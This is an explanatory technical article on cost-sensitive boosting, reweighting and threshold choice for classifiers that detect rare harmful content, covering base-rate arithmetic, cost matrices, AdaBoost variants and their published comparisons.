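# Cost-sensitive boosting and reweighting for rare harmful-content classes

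## Rare misuse, unequal costs and the arithmetic of false alarms

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes after learning from labelled examples. Companies that run chatbots and social platforms use classifiers to find harmful content, such as requests for help with malware or threatening posts. Most learning methods treat every training example as equally important. This works badly when only one item in several thousand is harmful, because labelling every harmful item as harmless adds almost nothing to the total error.

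Cost-sensitive learning methods change this default. Reweighting makes errors on some classes count for more in the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. Resampling changes how many examples of each class the learner sees, by copying, generating or discarding examples. Cost-sensitive boosting adds error costs to boosting, which combines many weak learners (simple classifiers, each slightly better than chance) into one strong classifier. Researchers have proposed versions of it since the late 1990s. Whether any of these methods helps against misuse depends partly on arithmetic that applies to all of them.

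### Measuring a detector of rare events

The misuse class, or positive class, is the rare, harmful category that the classifier must find. Everything else is benign. Prevalence is the share of traffic that truly belongs to the misuse class. If a service handles a million conversations and 100 of them are misuse, prevalence is 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

A classifier usually gives each item a score, and the operator flags every item that scores above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of misuse that the classifier flags. At 90% recall, it flags 90 of the 100 misuse conversations and misses 10. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are misuse, and the flag rate is the share of all traffic that is flagged.

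Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, is the measure most people would reach for, and it is useless here. A program that calls every conversation benign makes 100 mistakes in a million, so it is 99.99% accurate. Here it is beside three classifiers that all reach 90% recall:

| Classifier | Misuse flagged | False alarms | Precision | Flag rate | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
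| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 99.990% |
| False-positive rate 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 1.009% | 98.999% |
| False-positive rate 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% | 0.059% | 99.949% |
| False-positive rate 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% | 0.019% | 99.989% |

The program that never flags anything has the highest accuracy of the four, so anyone who selects models by accuracy on this traffic will choose it. It makes 100 mistakes, while even the last classifier, which finds nine-tenths of the misuse and raises only about 100 false alarms, makes about 110.

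The flag rate is close to the false-positive rate when false alarms far outnumber real detections, as in the second row. In the last row, it is nearly double the false-positive rate because almost half the flags are correct.

All these figures describe a classifier at one threshold. To compare classifiers across thresholds, researchers measure how well the scores rank misuse above benign items. As the operator lowers the threshold from a very high value, recall rises and precision usually falls. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to prevalence for a random one, or 0.0001 in the example. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, uses AUPRC to judge a detector of abusive sessions on a hosted language model. Moving the threshold does not change AUPRC because it does not change the order of the scores. If a method raises recall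 but leaves AUPRC unchanged, lowering the threshold would probably have achieved the same result.

### Why the false-positive rate dominates

Write π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is weighted by almost one and the first by almost zero. For half of all flags to be correct, f can be at most about π times r, which is roughly 0.009% in the example, or one benign conversation in 11,000. Improving recall barely raises precision. If the classifier with a 1% false-positive rate found all 100 misuse conversations instead of 90, its precision would rise from 0.9% to 1.0%.

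The formula is Bayes' theorem, and ignoring π when estimating the answer is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied the point to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The paper explains the fallacy with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

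Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so 20 records in the million are intrusive. Even if the detector finds all 20, its false-alarm rate has to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If detection drops to 70% at the same false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms falls only to 58%. The inputs are assumptions about a hypothetical site, but the conclusion depends little on them, because ordinary records would far outnumber intrusive ones at any plausible number of intrusions.

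A classifier's reported precision therefore means little without the prevalence of misuse in the test data. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 98.9% on a test set that is half misuse and half benign. At the same rates, its precision on the million conversations is 0.9%.

Axelsson also considered how false alarms affect the person who reads them. No experiments on this existed for intrusion detection, so Axelsson drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. Attackers can exploit this distrust, and Axelsson cites old advice to intruders to tackle an electronic alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to it going off for nothing.

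### How rare harmful content is in real traffic

The 0.01% in the example is in line with the lower figures that providers publish. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model family, includes a forecast based on past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had the new model rewrite the final answer in each conversation, then labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.0086% of turns would violate its harassment policy and about 0.07% would violate its policy on sexual content. These are rates of harmful model answers before other safeguards act, which are related to rates of user misuse but not quite the same.

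Social platforms report somewhat higher rates. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and that of violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%. Meta also reports that its enforcement precision averaged around 91% on Facebook. High precision is therefore possible on rare content, but a platform can achieve it by acting only on the clearest cases, and precision doesn't measure how much violating content the platform missed.

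Prevalence also depends on whether one counts messages or users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. These users are in distress rather than misusing the service, but the measurement problem is the same. Prevalence is seven times lower for a detector that scores messages than for one that scores a user's whole week. For misuse, Lee prefers to score whole sessions, arguing that a single prompt is nearly uninformative because one that trips a safety filter could come from a curious researcher or be an attacker's first probe.

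All such figures are less certain than their decimals suggest, because a provider usually needs a classifier to measure prevalence. Suppose an analyst runs the classifier with the 1% false-positive rate over the million conversations and treats the flag rate as the prevalence. The estimate will be a hundred times too high. Subtracting the expected false alarms helps only if the analyst knows the false-positive rate very precisely. If the true rate is 1.05% and the analyst assumes 1%, about 500 false alarms remain in the count, five times the number of real cases. OpenAI cautions in the system card that its automatic labels may be imprecise, particularly for low-prevalence behaviour.

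### The cost matrix and the threshold it implies

Precision of 0.9% sounds like failure. Whether it is one depends on what the two kinds of error cost, and a cost matrix sets that out. Write cFN for the cost of a false negative (a missed misuse item) and cFP for the cost of a false positive (a false alarm):

| | Truly misuse | Truly benign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag | 0 | cFP |
| Let through | cFN | 0 |

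Nikolaou, Edakunni and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-sensitive boosting algorithms*, derive the best decision from this matrix in a few lines. Let p be the probability that an item is misuse. Flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × cFP. Letting it through is a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost of that is p × cFN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

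p × cFN > (1 − p) × cFP.

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (cFN + cFP) > cFP, and so the rule is to flag when

p > cFP / (cFP + cFN).

The threshold depends only on the cost ratio, which is the cost of a missed misuse item divided by the cost of a false alarm. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5, the default for an ordinary classifier. With a ratio of 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The rule then flags items that score just above the threshold, even though about 1,000 in 1,001 of them are benign.

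This is ordinary practice in other fields, although it looks perverse. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

In the example of a million conversations, whether the classifier with the 1% false-positive rate is worth using depends on how much a miss costs relative to a false alarm. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much, letting everything through costs 100,000, measured in units of one false alarm. The classifier costs about 20,000, half from its 10,000 false alarms and half from the 10 cases it misses. It cuts the total cost by four-fifths, even though about 99 in 100 of its flags are wrong. If a miss costs only 10 times as much as a false alarm, letting everything through costs 1,000 and the classifier costs about 10,100, roughly ten times more. The break-even ratio is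 about 111. A large number of false alarms can therefore be what the stated costs call for, and the number alone does not show whether the detector was set up badly.

The stated costs are the weak part of this rule, because nobody has measured the harm of missing a request about a biological weapon. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and accepted many false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that it did so because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. That is a judgement about the cost ratio, though Anthropic attaches no number to it. The ratio can also be inferred from a threshold. An operator who flags only above a probability of 5% is behaving as if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, even if its policy document gives a different ratio.

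A single ratio for all misuse is also a simplification. In Elkan's card-payment example, refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank 20 dollars by annoying the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one gains it 20 dollars. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these values, the bank should refuse a 100-dollar purchase when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a 1,000-dollar purchase when it exceeds about 4%. Misuse varies at least as much. Lee lists a different consequence for each type of abuse, from runaway consumption of computing power to extortion and malware, so one threshold for all of them will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

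The harm from a false alarm depends on what the flag triggers. Suspending an innocent user's account is serious. A fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model, is a smaller burden. The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cybersecurity activity than those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges the friction for benign users and lets them easily retry on a less capable model. Under the expected-cost rule, a milder consequence for the user justifies a lower threshold.

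The rule assigns the same cost to every false alarm, which becomes harder to justify when a human reviewer reads every flag. At two minutes each, 10,000 alarms take more than 330 hours to clear, for 90 real cases, and if Axelsson is right about operators, the reviewer will stop checking carefully long before the end. The classifier's recall stays at 90%, but the recall of the whole system, including the reviewer, falls. Automatic blocking doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention, which is one reason the same scores may need different thresholds for blocking and for review.

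The rule also requires p to be a real probability. Many classifiers produce scores that rank items well but are wrong as probabilities, and at a threshold of 0.1%, a small distortion in the scores can greatly change the number of flags. Calibration is meant to correct this by adjusting scores so that, for example, one in ten items scored 0.1 is truly positive.

### Three difficulties that people merge

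"Class imbalance" is the usual name for the whole problem, and it covers three different difficulties that call for different remedies.

A low share of positives reduces precision and also disrupts some learning methods directly. Elkan describes how C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, often prunes its tree to a single node that assigns everything to the common class. A classifier can also flag nothing and still rank items very well. If the most suspicious of a million conversations has a 30% chance of being misuse, a classifier that estimates the probabilities correctly and uses a threshold of 0.5 will flag none of them. Lowering the threshold would fix that classifier but not the pruned tree, which gives every item the same score.

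A low absolute number of positives is a separate problem from a low share of positives. At 0.01% prevalence, a service with a billion conversations has 100,000 misuse conversations to learn from, while a service with a million has only 100. A data set with 40 misuse examples and 40 benign ones is balanced but still far too small to show the variety of attacks. Giving each of the 40 misuse examples a thousandfold weight adds no information about the attacks that are missing.

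Collecting more examples is slow. Lee calculates that at 0.01% prevalence a provider must search through 10 million transactions to find 1,000 malicious ones. Outside researchers are worse off, since Lee knows of no public labelled data set of this kind. Providers have good reasons not to release one, because it would reveal how much abuse got through and show attackers which patterns the detectors pick up.

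Having few misuse examples also makes evaluation imprecise. With 100 misuse examples in a test set, a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points, so a method that appears to add three points may have added none. Measuring a low false-positive rate requires a large benign sample. A classifier with a true rate of 0.01% produces on average one false alarm in 10,000 benign items, so a sample of that size is too small to distinguish it from a classifier with twice that rate.

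Costs can be unequal even when neither class is rare. A lender whose applicants default half the time would still want a threshold other than 0.5 if a bad loan loses more than a good one earns. Unequal costs are confused with rarity because the two are interchangeable in the mathematics of the decision. Nikolaou and colleagues show that making false positives twice as costly has the same effect on the ideal decision as duplicating every benign example. But changing the costs cannot make up for a shortage of examples, such as an attack that never appears in the training data.

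Practitioners have four main approaches. Cost-sensitive boosting builds the cost ratio into training, usually by altering AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm. Resampling changes the mix of training examples but not the algorithm. Ordinary training with a calibrated threshold changes neither; it converts the classifier's scores into usable probabilities and then applies the expected-cost rule. The fourth approach combines better training examples, especially benign ones that resemble misuse, with staged classifiers, in which a low-compute first check passes doubtful items to a more careful one.

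## The case for building costs into boosting

Boosting trains its weak learners one after another, each on data weighted towards the mistakes of the one before. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published AdaBoost in 1997, and almost every cost-sensitive variant is a small change to it. The original penalizes a missed misuse item and a false alarm equally. The variants differ mainly in where in the algorithm they insert the costs.

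### One round of AdaBoost

Each training item has a label y, which is +1 for misuse and −1 for benign, and a weight. The weights start equal and add up to 1. A round has four steps:

1. Choose the weak learner with the lowest weighted error ε, the total weight of the items that it gets wrong. The weak learner is often a stump, a rule with a single test, such as whether a message contains a given word.
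2. Give this learner a vote α = ½ log((1 − ε)/ε), using natural logarithms. The vote is zero at an error of 0.5 and grows as the error falls.
3. Multiply the weight of every item that the learner got wrong by e^α, and the weight of every other item by e^−α.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

The score of a new item x is the sum of the votes,

f(x) = α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + …,

where h(x) is +1 if a learner labels the item misuse and −1 if it labels it benign. The classifier flags the item if the score is above zero.

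On a training set of 5 misuse items and 95 benign ones, AdaBoost starts by giving each item a weight of 0.01. With so few positives, the best single rule may well be the one that labels everything benign. Its error is 0.05, so its vote is ½ log 19, or 1.47. The update multiplies the weights of the five missed items by 4.36 and all the others by 0.23. After rescaling, each misuse item weighs 0.1 and each benign item about 0.005, so the five misuse items hold half of the total weight. After every round, the items that the latest learner got wrong hold exactly half. Labelling everything benign now has an error of 0.5, so AdaBoost must choose a different rule next.

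If each misuse item instead starts with 19 times the weight of a benign one, the five misuse items hold half of the total weight. The all-benign rule then has an error of 0.5 and gets no vote, so AdaBoost has to find a better rule in the first round.

In this example, lowering the threshold by 1.47 would produce exactly the same large apparent improvement as weighting the misuse items. The weighted run starts with the weights that the unweighted run reached after one round. From there, both runs choose the same learners with the same votes, so their scores differ by 1.47 for every item. The scores can differ by more than a constant only if the first learner in the unweighted run doesn't give every item the same label.

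*Untangling AdaBoost-based Cost-Sensitive Classification Part I* (Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro, 2015) explains that the formulas for the vote and the new weights both come from the exponential loss, e^(−y f(x)), averaged over the training items. The product y f(x), called the margin, is positive when the classifier is right and grows with the size of the score. Every mistake has a loss of at least 1, so the average loss is an upper limit on the error rate. Each round lowers that limit as far as one more weak learner can. Several of the variants change the weights without deriving the change from the loss, which causes some of their problems.

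### Why the threshold might not be enough

Moving the threshold after training doesn't change which learners AdaBoost has chosen. Viola and Jones object in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* that AdaBoost chooses them only to minimize total error. A detector that must miss almost nothing may need different features. The objection is strongest for very small classifiers. An ensemble of 500 stumps probably contains some that are useful at any threshold, but the first stage of Viola and Jones's face detector uses only one feature, and no threshold will help if that feature is the wrong one.

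Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro add a more theoretical argument. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the score that minimises the exponential loss is

f(x) = ½ log(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the item is misuse. If AdaBoost reached this ideal everywhere, a moved threshold would be right for any costs. But to classify well at equal costs, a score only has to cross zero in the right place, at p = 0.5, and have the correct sign elsewhere. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the threshold belongs at a probability of about 0.1%, where the ideal score is −3.45. Nothing in training makes the score accurate there. The loss even pushes the scores of correctly classified items further and further from zero, whether or not the ideal score is that extreme.

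This shows only that adjusting the threshold comes with no guarantee, not that it works badly. Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro acknowledge that the earlier Viola-Jones face detector relied on adjusting the threshold and was very successful.

### Costs in the starting weights

The simplest variant is the one in the worked example. It sets each item's starting weight in proportion to its cost,

D₁(i) ∝ c(i),

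where c(i) is cFN for a misuse item and cFP for a benign one, and then runs AdaBoost unchanged. Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro call it cost-generalized AdaBoost.

Published definitions of it differ, and the difference is large for rare classes. Nikolaou and colleagues give each item a weight equal to its cost, as in the formula. Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro instead give the misuse class a share cFN/(cFN + cFP) of the total weight, however few items it has. The two definitions agree on balanced data. With 5 misuse items, 95 benign ones and equal costs, the first leaves the weights equal and the second produces the 19-to-1 weighting. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the relative weight they give a misuse item differs by a factor of about 10,000.

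For years the literature dismissed starting weights as ineffective. Viola and Jones called the technique naive and argued that the first weak learner "absorbs the entire effect of the initial asymmetric weights", after which the remaining rounds are symmetric. Their remedy, asymmetric AdaBoost or AsymBoost, spreads the cost ratio over a fixed number of rounds T. Before each round it multiplies every weight by

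(cFN/cFP)^(y/2T).

This slightly raises the weight of misuse items and lowers that of benign items. With a cost ratio of 1,000 and 50 rounds, each step increases the weight of misuse items relative to benign ones by about 15%, which compounds to a factor of 1,000 over the 50 steps.

The worked example shows how AdaBoost's updates can weaken the initial weighting. The weights start at 19 to 1. If the first useful learner flags all 5 misuse items but also 40 of the 95 benign ones, its weighted error is 0.21 and its vote is 0.66. After the update, the 40 false alarms hold half of the weight, and the misuse items' share has fallen from 50% to 32%. AdaBoost will then choose the next learner largely for its ability to correct those false alarms.

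The starting weights still have an effect, though. In this and every later round, a misuse item weighs 19 times as much as a benign item that the classifier got equally right, because an item's weight is always its starting weight times e^(−y f(x)), rescaled.

Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro tested the point by repeating Viola and Jones's artificial example, in which misses were four times as costly as false alarms. Viola and Jones had stopped after four weak learners. Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro ran 50 rounds and found that many of the later learners were at least as asymmetric as the first. They then swapped the labels so that no single learner could absorb the asymmetry. The first learner labelled everything positive, and the ensemble's performance stayed flat until round 9, after which it improved in a way consistent with the costs.

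Two toy data sets are enough to refute a general claim that starting weights lose their effect. In these data sets, the effect can take six to nine rounds to appear, so Viola and Jones may still have been right about their own detector, whose first stages have only a few features.

AsymBoost, unlike the starting weights, has the number of rounds in its formula, so anyone who wants to add rounds later or trim the ensemble has to retrain it from the beginning.

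### The detector cascade

Face detection is a rare-event problem. Viola and Jones count about 50,000 windows (positions and sizes at which a face could appear) in a typical image and at most a few dozen faces, so at best about one window in a thousand is positive. They arrange 38 classifiers in a cascade. The first discards windows that are clearly not faces and passes the rest to a slightly larger classifier, and a window counts as a face only if it passes every stage. The first four stages use 1, 5, 20 and 50 features. The early stages discard so many windows that the average window goes through fewer than two stages, which lets the system process 15 images a second.

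If every stage of a cascade passes half of the non-faces that reach it, 20 stages together pass about one in a million. If every stage also loses 1% of the faces, the 20 stages lose 18% of them. A stage can therefore have a false-positive rate of 50% but must miss fewer than 1% of faces, which is why Viola and Jones wanted training itself to favour recall.

In their first experiment, they trained classifiers with four features on 1,500 faces and 5,000 non-faces, and tested them on 900 faces and another 5,000 non-faces. At 99% recall, AsymBoost produced about 20% fewer false positives than the version with only starting weights. They then trained a complete cascade with each method and ran both on a standard set of photographs. At 91% recall, the AsymBoost cascade produced half as many false positives as the other.

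The second result is more impressive but harder to interpret. Viola and Jones call the cascade they compare against "naive" in one sentence and "normal" in another, so it is unclear whether its training used any costs. They also warn that comparing cascades is risky, because the early stages determine which non-faces the later stages train on. Their finished detector found over 90% of faces with a false-positive rate of one in a million. The cascade structure accounts for most of that low rate, since both versions used it.

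### Costs in the update rule

Other variants change the third step of the round, which multiplies the weights. The table gives each variant's factor for an item with cost c, before rescaling.

| Variant | Learner got the item wrong | Learner got the item right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdaBoost | e^α | e^−α |
| AdaCost | e^(α(1 + c)/2) | e^(−α(1 − c)/2) |
| CSB0 | c | 1 |
| CSB1 | c × e | 1/e |
| CSB2 | c × e^α | e^−α |
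| AdaC1 | e^(cα) | e^(−cα) |
| AdaC2 | c × e^α | c × e^−α |
| AdaC3 | c × e^(cα) | c × e^(−cα) |

AdaCost came first, and Fan, Stolfo and colleagues (1999) proved that it lowers an upper bound on the total cost of errors on the training set. It scales costs to between 0 and 1, then raises the weights of high-cost items more when they are missed and lowers them less when they are classified correctly. With a vote of 1, a missed item's weight is multiplied by 2.6 if its cost is 0.9, and by 1.7 if its cost is 0.1. When the learner classifies these items correctly, the first loses 5% of its weight and the second loses 36%.

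*Distributed Data Mining in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Chan, Fan and colleagues, describes how the inventors tested it on credit card fraud. Chase Bank supplied 500,000 transactions from one year. A missed fraud cost the amount of the transaction, and each investigation cost a fixed overhead. The real overhead was a trade secret, so the researchers tried $60, $70, $80 and $90. They trained on one month of data and tested on the month two months later, because a bank needs about two months to learn whether a transaction was fraudulent. They repeated this for ten pairs of months, with 50 rounds of boosting each time.

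AdaCost had lower losses than AdaBoost in the great majority of cases. With the 60-dollar overhead, it reduced losses by about 3% of the gap between the largest and smallest possible losses. Losses fell fastest in the first few rounds, which fits the idea that including costs in training helps small ensembles most.

The test differs considerably from misuse detection. Fraud made up 20% of the Chase data, 2,000 times the prevalence in the example of a million conversations, and Chan and colleagues note that real fraud is much rarer than 20%. The experiment also compared AdaCost with plain AdaBoost and a single weak learner, but not with an AdaBoost whose threshold took account of the costs. Some of AdaCost's gain may therefore come from using the costs at all, rather than from building them into boosting.

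The CSB family (the letters stand for cost-sensitive boosting) is Kai Ming Ting's. It multiplies the weight of an item by its cost, but only when the learner gets the item wrong. All three versions begin with cost-weighted items, and they also change the final vote to

f(x) = Σ αₜhₜ(x) × (cFN if hₜ(x) = +1, cFP if hₜ(x) = −1),

so that a vote for misuse counts for more than a vote for benign. Ting (2000), in *A Comparative Study of Cost-Sensitive Boosting Algorithms*, found that a simplified variant, without one of AdaBoost's usual factors, was best at avoiding expensive errors and almost always beat AdaBoost.

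Ting also reported that cost-sensitive boosting tended to minimise the number of high-cost errors rather than the total cost. Adding a minimum-expected-cost rule at classification time greatly improved every variant tested. These results are awkward for advocates of the approach. If using costs in training had already produced the right decisions, applying them again at classification should have improved little.

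Yanmin Sun and colleagues proposed AdaC1, AdaC2 and AdaC3, which place the cost inside the exponent, outside it, or in both positions. They also recalculate the vote to match. Write R for the total of cost times weight over the items that the learner got right, and W for the same total over the items it got wrong. The votes for the first two are

AdaC1: α = ½ log((1 + R − W)/(1 − R + W))

AdaC2: α = ½ log(R/W).

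AdaC3 uses squared costs. If R₂ and W₂ are the corresponding totals with c² in place of c, its vote is

AdaC3: α = ½ log((R + W + R₂ − W₂)/(R + W − R₂ + W₂)).

The position of the cost matters a great deal. AdaC2 multiplies every item by its cost in every round, so the effect compounds. Nikolaou and colleagues work out that its ideal score contains an extra term that grows with the number of rounds, which in effect raises the cost ratio to the power of the number of rounds. After 50 rounds, a modest ratio of 2 has become about 10¹⁵, and the ideal decision is to flag practically everything. AdaC1 avoids this, but when the learner gets an expensive item right, that item oddly loses weight faster than a cheap one, unlike in AdaCost (see the last column of the table).

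### Costs in the loss, and asymmetry swapping

Hamed Masnadi-Shirazi and Nuno Vasconcelos regarded such changes to the update rule as heuristics with no guarantee of arriving at a good decision rule. They began with a new loss and derived the algorithm from it. Their Cost-Sensitive AdaBoost has the loss

e^(−cFN f(x)) for a misuse item, and e^(cFP f(x)) for a benign one.

The score that minimises it is

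f(x) = 1/(cFN + cFP) × log(cFN p / (cFP (1 − p))).

This is positive exactly when cFN × p is greater than cFP × (1 − p), so in theory the classifier follows the expected-cost rule. Training takes more computation, because no closed formula exists for the vote and the program has to solve an equation numerically for every candidate learner in every round. A later algorithm, AdaBoostDB, reaches the same solution more than 200 times faster.

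Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro put cost-weighted starting weights through the same derivation. The loss becomes cFN e^(−f(x)) for misuse and cFP e^(f(x)) for benign items, and the ideal score is

f(x) = ½ log(cFN p / (cFP (1 − p))).

The two scores have the same sign for every item. So the technique that Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos rejected passes their own test, and the two methods would make identical decisions if training were perfect.

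Training is not perfect, and here the two losses behave very differently. Let a miss cost twice as much as a false alarm, and compare a misuse item and a benign item with the same margin. With the costs in the exponent, their losses are:

| Margin | Misuse item | Benign item | Heavier item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 (wrong) | 7.39 | 2.72 | misuse, 2.7 times |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | equal |
| +1 (right) | 0.14 | 0.37 | benign, 2.7 times |
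| +3 (right) | 0.002 | 0.050 | benign, 20 times |

Misuse items weigh more than benign ones only while the classifier gets them wrong. As training proceeds, more items get positive margins, and the emphasis moves to the benign ones. Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro call this asymmetry swapping. It hardly affects errors on the training set, because it begins once the classifier gets the items right. But on new data, the classifier may make more mistakes on the class the costs were meant to protect. With cost-weighted starting weights, the misuse item weighs twice as much as the benign one at every margin, so swapping cannot occur.

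### The 2015 comparison

The algorithms had previously been tested in separate experiments on separate data. Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro (2015), in *Untangling AdaBoost-based Cost-Sensitive Classification Part II*, tested them all under the same conditions. They used two artificial data sets and six real ones, including credit risk, spam and face images. On each, they tried 19 cost settings, ranging from misses being a hundred times as costly as false alarms to the reverse. They used stumps for all the weak learners and averaged results over three splits of the data.

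Their main measure is the normalised expected cost, an average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate weighted by the cost of each kind of error. For every data set and cost setting, they recorded how far each algorithm fell short of the best one. They made the same comparison for the plain error rate to detect saturation, their word for when a classifier gives every item the same label.

| Algorithm | Average gap in expected cost | Average gap in plain error |
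| --- | --- | --- |
| AdaC1 | 0.014 | 0.051 |
| Cost-generalized AdaBoost | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| AsymBoost | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| CSB0 | 0.051 | 0.221 |
| AdaBoost with a moved threshold | 0.053 | 0.019 |
| CSB2 | 0.068 | 0.309 |
| AdaC2 | 0.071 | 0.300 |
| Cost-Sensitive AdaBoost | 0.072 | 0.020 |
| AdaC3 | 0.074 | 0.299 |
| CSB1 | 0.079 | 0.320 |
| AdaCost | 0.227 | 0.181 |

The five algorithms that multiply weights by the cost in repeated rounds (the CSB family, AdaC2 and AdaC3) saturate badly. AdaCost comes last by a wide margin, despite its success on fraud. It was among the best on one artificial data set and nearly always among the best on breast cancer, but on others it was wrong more than half the time. Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro attribute this to AdaCost choosing a learner by one criterion and calculating its vote by another, which can even give a chosen learner a negative vote.

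Swapping also appeared in practice. On the radar data, the face images and one artificial data set, Cost-Sensitive AdaBoost first favoured the class with the higher error cost but ended up favouring the other. Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro picked these cases because the effect was clearest there, and say it was subtler elsewhere. Cost-generalized AdaBoost beat Cost-Sensitive AdaBoost overall, and trained 18 times faster than even its faster version, AdaBoostDB.

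AdaC1 had the lowest average cost, but Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro recommend cost-generalized AdaBoost. AdaC1 did worse on the face images, the most complex data in the study with 63,960 features, and seemed to suffer from swapping at medium and high costs. That would fit its update rule, which has the same form as Cost-Sensitive AdaBoost's. The recommendation rests partly on theory, since a single data set is weak evidence against the method with the lowest average cost.

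The comparison has a more basic limitation for rare misuse because Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro tested unequal costs but not rare classes. They made every data set half positive and half negative, discarding items from the larger class where necessary. The data sets ranged from 126 to 1,813 items per class.

The balanced design also makes flagging everything look better than it would on real traffic. If misses cost 100 times as much as false alarms and half of the items are positive, a program that flags every item has a normalised expected cost of 1/101, or about 0.01. A real classifier that misses 1% of positives has the same expected cost even with no false alarms. The leading algorithms differed little except at such extreme settings, where AdaC1 was also the worst of them at telling the classes apart. Part of its advantage may therefore come from a stronger tendency to flag nearly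 everything.

With realistic numbers, misuse detection can even fall at the opposite end of the range. In the example of a million conversations with a cost ratio of 1,000, flagging every benign conversation would cost about ten times as much as missing all the misuse. This corresponds to the setting in the balanced experiment where a false alarm costs ten times as much as a miss.

The moved threshold finished fifth in this comparison, which is the comparison's best evidence for putting costs into training. But Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro set that threshold on the same items that AdaBoost had trained on, where its scores are likely to be more extreme than on new data. Viola and Jones had used a separate validation set. Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro argue that a separate set for the threshold is really just more training data, and that it is unclear how to divide the examples between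 the two purposes. They also did not calibrate the scores. Nikolaou and colleagues did so a year later and favoured the original AdaBoost with a shifted threshold.

Iosifidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022) object in *AdaCC* that most earlier methods need the user to supply costs, which often means a slow search for values that work. SMOTEBoost and RUSBoost, which resample the data in each boosting round, are exceptions. AdaCC sets the costs itself by measuring the current ensemble's miss rate and false-positive rate after each round and raising the cost of the class with the higher error rate. On 27 imbalanced data sets, Iosifidis and colleagues report better results than 12 other cost-sensitive methods, with recall improvements of 7.4% to 85.5%.

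This removes a setting that is hard to choose, but it also removes the operator's judgement about harm. The rule pushes the two error rates towards each other, and equal error rates are a poor target when misuse is rare. If both were 5% on the million conversations, the classifier would catch 95 cases of misuse and raise about 50,000 false alarms.

### Class weights in gradient-boosted trees

Most people who use boosting now use gradient-boosted trees rather than AdaBoost. Each round adds a small decision tree that moves the scores in the direction that most reduces a loss, usually the logistic loss, which is −log of the probability the model gave the correct class. XGBoost, a widely used library for this, has a setting called scale_pos_weight that multiplies the loss of every positive item by a constant w. Cost-generalized AdaBoost uses the same idea with a different loss. The multiplier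 is the same at every margin, so it cannot cause swapping.

In the earlier example with 5 misuse and 95 benign items, suppose the model starts by giving every item a probability of 0.5. The slope of the loss then has size 0.5 for every item, pushing the score up for misuse items and down for benign ones, so the totals are 2.5 upwards and 47.5 downwards. A tree that cannot separate the items will therefore lower all the scores. With w set to 19, both totals are 47.5 and such a tree changes nothing, just as the all-benign learner got no vote.

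If training were perfect, the model's output q would satisfy

q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p).

When w is 1,000, an item with a true probability of 0.1% gets an output of about 0.5, so the default threshold of 0.5 implements the expected-cost rule for a cost ratio of 1,000. However, the output is no longer a probability, and reading 0.5 as a 50% chance of misuse overstates the true chance by a factor of 500.

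When training is limited, as it is in practice, the weight can do something that a threshold cannot. XGBoost does not create a leaf (a final group of items in a tree) unless the sum of q(1 − q) over its items reaches a minimum, which is 1 by default. Once the outputs of an unweighted model have fallen to around 0.01%, each item adds about 0.0001 to this sum, so a leaf needs some 10,000 items. A tree then cannot isolate a cluster of 50 similar misuse conversations, however distinctive they are. The weight multiplies each misuse item's contribution to the sum as well as its loss, and with w at 1,000 the cluster easily reaches the minimum. But a single misuse item does too, so the tree can memorise one odd example. Lowering the minimum directly would have the same two effects without distorting the probabilities.

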